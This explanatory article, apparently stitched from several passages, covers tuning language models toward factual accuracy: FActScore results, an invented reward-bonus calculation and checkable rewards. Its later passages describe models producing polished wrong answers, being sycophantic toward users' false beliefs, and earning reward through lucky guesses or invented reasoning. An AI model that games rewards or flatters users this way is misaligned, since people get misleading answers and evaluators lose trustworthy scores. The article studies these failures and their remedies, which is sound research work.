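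The full method raised FActScore on biographies by 5.6 points compared with conventional fine-tuning and DPO. Its win rate against the conventionally tuned model on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts was 51.2%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Accuracy therefore improved without a detectable loss of preference.

The two scores come from different questions, however. The tuned model also gave less detail about unfamiliar subjects, so some of the gain may come from making fewer risky claims, which is still a real improvement for a user who would have believed those claims. The main drawback is having to check the facts in every sampled answer.

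### Adding a reward for correct answers

When a program can check the answer, developers can reward correctness directly. In an invented example, a polished wrong answer scores 0.6 points higher on the preference reward than a plain correct one, and the starting model gives them equal probability. With β = 0.2, tuning on preference alone reduces the correct answer's probability to 5%. Adding a bonus of 0.5 for correctness raises it to 38%, and a bonus of 1 raises it to 88%. The correct answer becomes the more likely one only when the bonus exceeds the 0.6-point advantage from style. Among correct answers, the preference reward is still highest for the one people like best.

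One of these remedies, reinforcement learning from checkable rewards, is already in use. In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues describe it as one of three main approaches, alongside training on human feedback and training on AI feedback, and Tülu 3's developers used it in their last stage. The studies of the other remedies used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so they don't show whether companies apply those methods to their leading assistants.

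Wen and colleagues found that correctness improved when they rewarded it. Their experiments are still the closest to a causal test, though critics found bugs in related parts of the work. Wang and colleagues' survey does not report both preference and accuracy scores from before and after adding a reward for correctness, so it can't show how much of the loss a mixed reward recovers.

Checkable rewards also have weaknesses. Wang and colleagues warn that a program which checks only the final answer gives full credit for a correct answer reached by a lucky guess or invented reasoning. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing can raise the model's score but never lower it. If a wrong answer loses 1 point instead, guessing raises the average score only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right.

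Most everyday requests have no answer that a program can check, and rewarding correct mathematics may do nothing to reduce sycophancy. Developers could also reward correct answers to factual questions in which the user states a wrong belief, because the belief doesn't change the correct answer. To test whether the model had become less sycophantic in general, they would then need questions that were not used in training, preferably with the false beliefs worded differently.
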